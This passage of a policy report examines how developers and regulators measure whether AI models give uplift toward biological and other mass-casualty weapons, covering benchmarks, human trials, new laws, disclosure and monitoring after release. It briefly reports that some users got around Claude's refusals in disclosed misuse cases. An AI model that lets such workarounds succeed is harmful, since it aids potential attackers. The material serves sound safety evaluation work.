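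Outsiders have only a limited ability to check the resulting decisions. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for the CB-2 ruling on Mythos 5.1 and noted that the ruling depends on evaluations that require a lot of human work. These are harder to repeat than a benchmark, especially without access to the unrestricted model. An unreliable process can also produce the right decision. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model under ASL-3 but thought the company's process was "breaking down".

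### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act goes furthest in requiring tests. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that covers the most capable models, must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which includes CBRN risks and lists human uplift studies as one possible evaluation method. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, require its provider to restrict or withdraw it.

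California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they set thresholds and assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise those assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law counts expert-level help with CBRN weapons as a catastrophic risk if it could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. It excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form, so the choice of baseline now affects what counts as a catastrophic risk under the law.

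New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and gives them 72 hours to report safety incidents. Anthropic already uses one compliance framework for California's law and the European code, under which it also brings in external evaluators.

None of these laws requires a randomized trial with human participants or defines how much uplift is too much. In California and New York, developers still choose most of their own thresholds and burdens of proof, though they must publish their frameworks. Bettelheim and Owens report growing calls for the US government to review new models itself instead of relying on voluntary consultations with companies. A government reviewer would have less financial interest in the result but would have to decide on the same incomplete evidence.

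## Which set of studies could answer the question

The new laws largely let developers choose which studies to run. No single study design covers every step from a model's knowledge to an attack, and Paskov and colleagues conclude that policy decisions should be based on several studies with complementary designs. The table compares the candidate designs.

| Design | Question | What a positive result supports | What a null or low result supports | Cost and time | Main blind spot |
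|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Can the model solve set problems? | The model has knowledge that could help someone | The model probably can't guide a novice through harder work, if testers got its best performance | $0.4 million to $2.9 million to build, days to rerun | Whether people can use the answers |
| Red-team exercise | Can a skilled tester get dangerous help? | The safeguards have a gap | These testers found nothing with these methods | Hours or days of specialists' time | What the same testers could do without AI |
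| Planning trial | Do people write better plans with AI? | AI improves plans in the graders' opinion | Large gains on these tasks are unlikely, if the trial was big enough | Hours to weeks per participant, plus recruitment and grading | Whether the plans would work |
| Laboratory trial | Do people get further in physical work with AI? | AI helps people like these with work like this | Large gains for these people are unlikely, if the trial was big enough | $1.9 million and more than a year's work for four people | Dangerous materials, secrecy and other kinds of attacker |
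| Cyber range | Can a person or an agent take over this network? | The attack works on this network | The attack fails within this budget | Months to build, then about $85 to $430 per run | Human defenders |
| Expert elicitation | How much would a result change the risk? | Experts expect more harm | Experts expect little change | Weeks to months | Too few real attacks to check the estimates |
| Monitoring after release | Who tries to misuse the model? | Some people are trying | Very little, since misuse can go unnoticed | Continuous | Downloaded models, and what the person could have done without AI |

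The benchmark costs are estimates for the VCT and LAB-Bench from Righetti's lessons article for METR, and the laboratory figures are for the Active Site trial. On these figures, a large trial costs about as much as a benchmark. Developers can rerun a benchmark on every new model, but this advantage disappears if models soon become too capable for it to be informative. If a $2.9 million benchmark is informative for only a year, it costs more per year than running one Active Site trial annually.

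### From a threat model to a trial

Researchers should begin with a threat model and a threshold, because these determine what later studies must measure. They should also state in advance which results would prove them wrong. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found no such statement in any of them.

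Experts can help set the threshold by forecasting, before a trial, how much each possible result would change the risk of an attack, as Parry and colleagues asked them to do for the Active Site trial. Most of those forecasters also thought that success at the trial's tasks was strongly correlated with the ability to construct an influenza virus. This is only their opinion, but it gives some support for using the tasks as a stand-in for that ability.

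Each new model then takes a set of benchmarks that leave room for improvement. The test by Reilly and colleagues qualifies, since the best of five agents met 41% of the criteria and the weakest 18%. It is also quick, as GPT-6 Astra took a median of five minutes per task. But it has only 20 tasks, and the 95% intervals for the best two scores extend at least about seven points on each side, so it could easily miss a small improvement.

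The format of a test can also affect whether it shows a difference between models. OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% on an early version of the VCT in which they had to pick a single right answer. When SecureBio later required all the right answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A developer who used only the easier format would have had no reason to test further.

If a model does no better than one that researchers have already tested with people, the developer can provisionally rely on the earlier result. If it does clearly better, the next step is a planning trial. Amazon's trial is a good starting point because Gupta and colleagues fixed their decision rule in advance. An improved version would let both groups search the web and would add a third group that revises its plans without AI.

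Much of the work in a planning trial is grading. Amazon needed one or two extra experts whenever the initial graders disagreed strongly about a plan. Gupta and colleagues suggest that AI systems could give preliminary scores for experts to check. This would save time, but an AI grader might give higher scores to plans that sound AI-written, so researchers would first have to compare its scores with those of people grading without its help.

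Developers also have to decide how to combine the results of the stages. Suppose a benchmark, a planning trial and a laboratory trial each have an 80% chance of detecting a dangerous model, and their errors are independent. If a model counts as dangerous only when all three detect it, the programme will miss 49% of dangerous models (1 − 0.8³). If one detection is enough, it will miss fewer than 1%, but if each study also has a 10% chance of a false alarm, this rule will count 27% of harmless models as dangerous. A reasonable compromise is to add temporary safeguards after an early warning and use the later, better studies to decide whether to keep them.

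### Laboratory trials every six months

A laboratory trial takes too long to run for every release, so Righetti proposes running trials about every six months instead, each covering several models. Developers would still use benchmarks for individual releases, and the trials would show what the benchmark scores mean for people doing physical work.

This is a good use of expensive trials. So far, researchers have only one large trial to compare with benchmark scores, and its participants used models that already outscored most virologists on the VCT. A second trial with better models would suggest how fast laboratory success rises with test scores, and researchers would need a third to check the trend. MATS's *Active Site*, a page for prospective research fellows, mentions a new study of novices in 2026, but no results seem to be public yet.

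Publication time matters as much as the interval between trials. The Active Site trial lasted two months, and its results came out about six months later. If trials started every six months, results for a model released just after one began could take 14 months, with six months until the next trial, two for the trial itself and six for publication. Holding trials every three months would reduce this to 11 months. Publishing within one month would reduce it to nine without any extra trials.

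Two trials a year would cost about $3.8 million at Active Site's prices. Righetti thinks the main barrier is finding capable staff, especially people who can run the operation, and the number of teams needed supports this. If each trial takes a team more than a year, starting one every six months requires at least three teams. Active Site plans to repeat the study, and later trials should be quicker because it now has working tasks and procedures.

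Righetti also says that adding another model is straightforward once researchers have recruited the participants. That is true if everyone in the AI group can choose among the models, but such a trial can't show which model helped. Measuring a particular model's effect requires a separate group. Adding another 77 people would cost almost $1 million at the average cost per participant, though probably less in practice because most costs are fixed.

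Between trials, researchers can give newer models the questions that participants asked. The transcripts that Rodriguez and colleagues analysed are useful for this because they contain the vague and badly written prompts that benchmarks usually lack. But a better first answer would have changed the rest of the conversation, so old transcripts can't replace new participants.

Righetti's proposal applies only if developers can meaningfully reverse a release. It also fails if the possible harm between trials is intolerable or the next trial is too far away. These conditions are sensible, but tighter safeguards can't take back advice that a model has already given. If results take 14 months, an attacker could have had more than a year of help by then.

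The schedule therefore suits models that run on a company's own servers and have at least basic safeguards. Developers of open-weight models would have to wait for the results before publishing the weights. Meanwhile, they could offer the model through their own servers, so people would get some of its benefits before the full release.

### A worked case with three trained people

In this hypothetical case, a developer wants to know whether its new model, X, materially helps a small trained group make a known pathogen. The group is three people with master's degrees in biology, who have a small laboratory and a year. The baseline is what they could do with the internet but without AI.

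The developer and the government first agree on a limit for how much X may raise laboratory success. Experts estimate that one such group tries every ten years, and that 5% of the groups that succeed in the laboratory would also complete all the other steps. If X raised laboratory success by 15 percentage points, the expected number of attacks would increase by 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.15, or 0.00075 a year, which is about one extra attack every 1,300 years. The developer and the government decide that this is the largest increase they will accept, so they set the limit at 15 percentage points.

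X then beats its predecessor on the hardest benchmark questions, and trained people write better plans with it in a planning trial. The developer adds temporary safeguards and pays for a laboratory trial, in which 100 teams of three use X and another 100 don't. Each team has to complete a harmless project from start to finish. At Active Site's cost per participant, a trial with 600 people would cost about $7.5 million, and trained people would probably cost more.

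The researchers register their rule in advance. They will report *material uplift* if the whole 95% confidence interval for the gain is above 15 points, and *uplift below the limit* if the whole interval is below 15. Otherwise the result is *undecided*. The table shows five possible results.

| Teams finishing without AI | Teams finishing with X | Gain in points (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
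| 30 of 100 | 62 of 100 | 32 (19 to 45) | Material uplift |
| 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 20 (7 to 33) | Undecided |
| 30 of 100 | 38 of 100 | 8 (−5 to 21) | Undecided |
| 30 of 100 | 31 of 100 | 1 (−12 to 14) | Uplift below the limit |
| 2 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 1 (−3 to 5) | Undecided, because the task was too hard |

With a gain of 20 points, X clearly helps, but the true gain could still be below the limit. Amazon's rule is more lenient because it requires only a significant gain and an estimate above the minimum size, so with a minimum of 15 points, this result would count as material. The gains of 8 points and 1 point are both null results, but only the 1-point result rules out a gain above the limit.

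The last result would pass a rule based only on the interval, which ends at 5 points. But when almost nobody finishes the task, even a model that makes success several times as likely adds only a few points. The researchers should therefore also require in advance that, say, at least 15% of the teams without AI finish. Otherwise a developer could get a reassuring result by choosing a nearly impossible task.

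Testing more teams could settle some undecided cases. If a trial four times as large again showed a gain of 8 points, the interval would run from about 1.5 to 14.5 points, with its upper end just below the limit. That trial would need 2,400 trained people and cost about $30 million. Some cases will therefore stay undecided in practice, and whether the temporary safeguards remain will depend on who has the burden of proof.

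A larger trial also wouldn't make the experts' estimates more accurate. A gain of 32 points implies 0.0016 extra attacks a year, with a range of about 0.0009 to 0.0023 based on the trial's interval. If the experts' figure for attempts could be ten times too high or too low, the range is 0.00016 to 0.016. Once a trial is reasonably large, better evidence about how many groups try may be worth more than extra participants.

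### What practitioners would change

The people interviewed by Paskov and colleagues propose several ways to make trials faster and easier to compare. One is a shared library of tasks, funded and used by several organisations. This would save each team from inventing and piloting its own tasks, and make results easier to combine. The library should include scoring for individual steps as well as finished projects, so that a trial is still informative when few participants finish. But if the tasks leak, developers may train models on them, and if every trial uses the same tasks, all the trials will leave the same things untested.

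Developers could also guarantee that a model won't change during a trial, by giving researchers secure access to a fixed version without releasing it publicly. The findings would then apply to a known model, though perhaps one that few people still use by the time the results are published. Only developers can provide this access, so outside researchers depend on their cooperation.

Practitioners also want conventions for baselines, with a standard set of tools for each common type of study. Weapons trials would be better with two comparison groups than with one. A group without AI would show the total effect of AI, and a group with the best model already available would show what the new release adds. This would solve the "boiling frog" problem, in which each release adds little over the last while the total effect keeps growing, but it requires about 50% more participants.

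To reduce cheating, researchers could provide restricted laptops and let participants admit after the trial, without penalty, that they used forbidden AI. Researchers could also have AI agents try the tasks before volunteers arrive, which would be an inexpensive way to find broken instructions or unintended shortcuts.

Trials with experts are the hardest of these improvements to organise. Righetti points out that expert teams are harder to recruit than novices, that success is harder to define in original research than in an established procedure, and that original research needs stricter oversight. Hiring experts is expensive in other fields too. One practitioner who studied AI in legal work recruited law students because lawyers' time cost too much.

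Staggered product releases might offer a partial solution. Companies often give some customers access before others, and a practitioner suggested using this as a natural experiment. If a company gave vetted biology laboratories access in random order, researchers could compare the progress of those with access and those still waiting. The scientists would be doing their own legitimate work, so nobody would have to pay them to take part. This would measure how much AI helps experts in general, but not how much it helps them with the steps specific to a weapon.

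### Reporting results without spreading dangerous knowledge

Other researchers can't judge a study if they don't know how it was done. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard from August 2025, has 28 criteria for reporting benchmark results in chemistry and biology. They cover the threat model, how the test was built and scored, what was done to get the model's best performance, the results, the comparison with people, and the conclusions. A report can meet every criterion and still describe a bad test, because STREAM covers only how well the test is reported.

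Some criteria are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. Of these, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one of the three model reports from 2025, and the other seven were met by none. No company gave an example question or full details of how it had tried to get the best performance from its model. The reports came out before STREAM. The three people who graded them had helped write the standard, but they let the companies comment on the grades before publication.

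Missing details can change what a result seems to mean. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When the graders added experts' scores, Gemini did better than the experts on three of six tests and came close to them on the other three. This comparison was also imperfect, because the experts had taken a harder version of the VCT than Gemini had.

STREAM so far offers only preliminary guidance on human trials, which raise harder disclosure problems than benchmarks do. A full account of a trial in which a model gave dangerous help could show attackers which model to use and for which step. For benchmarks, STREAM's solution is for developers to leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent third party such as a government institute, and publish that party's statement. This could also work for trials if the third party has the expertise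 and independence to disagree with the developer.

Secrecy can also distort the public evidence. For commercial or security reasons, researchers did not expect to publish three of the 16 studies they discussed with Paskov and colleagues. If alarming results are more likely to stay secret than reassuring ones, the published studies will make AI look safer than it is. Researchers could reduce this bias by announcing every trial before it starts and publishing at least its conclusion, even when they have to withhold the details.

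### Watching for misuse after release

Developers can also look for people who try to misuse a model after its release. This is the only design in the comparison table that lets them observe real attackers. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that all five biology cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 involved scientists. That is a reason to include trained people in trials, though five detected cases can't show what share of attackers have training. Novices may be harder to detect, or may use other models.

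According to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report, some of the users in Anthropic's cases got around the restrictions after Claude had refused them, and the company took this as a warning sign. But attackers are so rare that even an accurate filter mostly flags innocent people. If ten users in a million are attackers, and a filter flags 90% of them and 0.1% of everyone else, someone will have to investigate nine attackers and about 1,000 other people.

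Finding a real plot wouldn't show how much AI contributed. Police in India investigated a suspected bioterrorism plot in which a doctor and others allegedly used chatbots and AI search tools, but it is unclear whether these tools helped them.

Monitoring is more useful for improving the other studies. If users often ask for help with a step that trials leave out, the next trial should include a harmless version of it. Confirmed cases can also improve forecasts of how many people try. But each company sees only its own users, and nobody can monitor a model that people run on their own computers. Gounder stresses that Anthropic acted voluntarily, so other companies may not look as carefully or report what they find.

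### What money can and can't fix

Money could pay for much of what is missing, including larger and longer trials, trained participants, second comparison groups and cyber ranges with human defenders. The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Part of this is for research on medicines and vaccines. Even a tenth of the government's share would pay for several trials the size of Active Site's, but training enough people to run them would take longer than funding them.

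Ethics and law rule out trials with real terrorists, dangerous pathogens or actual attacks, so Gupta and colleagues call for better stand-ins.

Researchers could, for example, measure how much AI helps with several harmless projects of increasing difficulty. If it helped less as the projects became harder, that would be some reason to expect little help with a dangerous agent that is harder still to make. If it helped more, results from the easy projects alone would be falsely reassuring. In both cases, researchers would still have to judge how far the results from the hardest permitted project apply to a real weapon.
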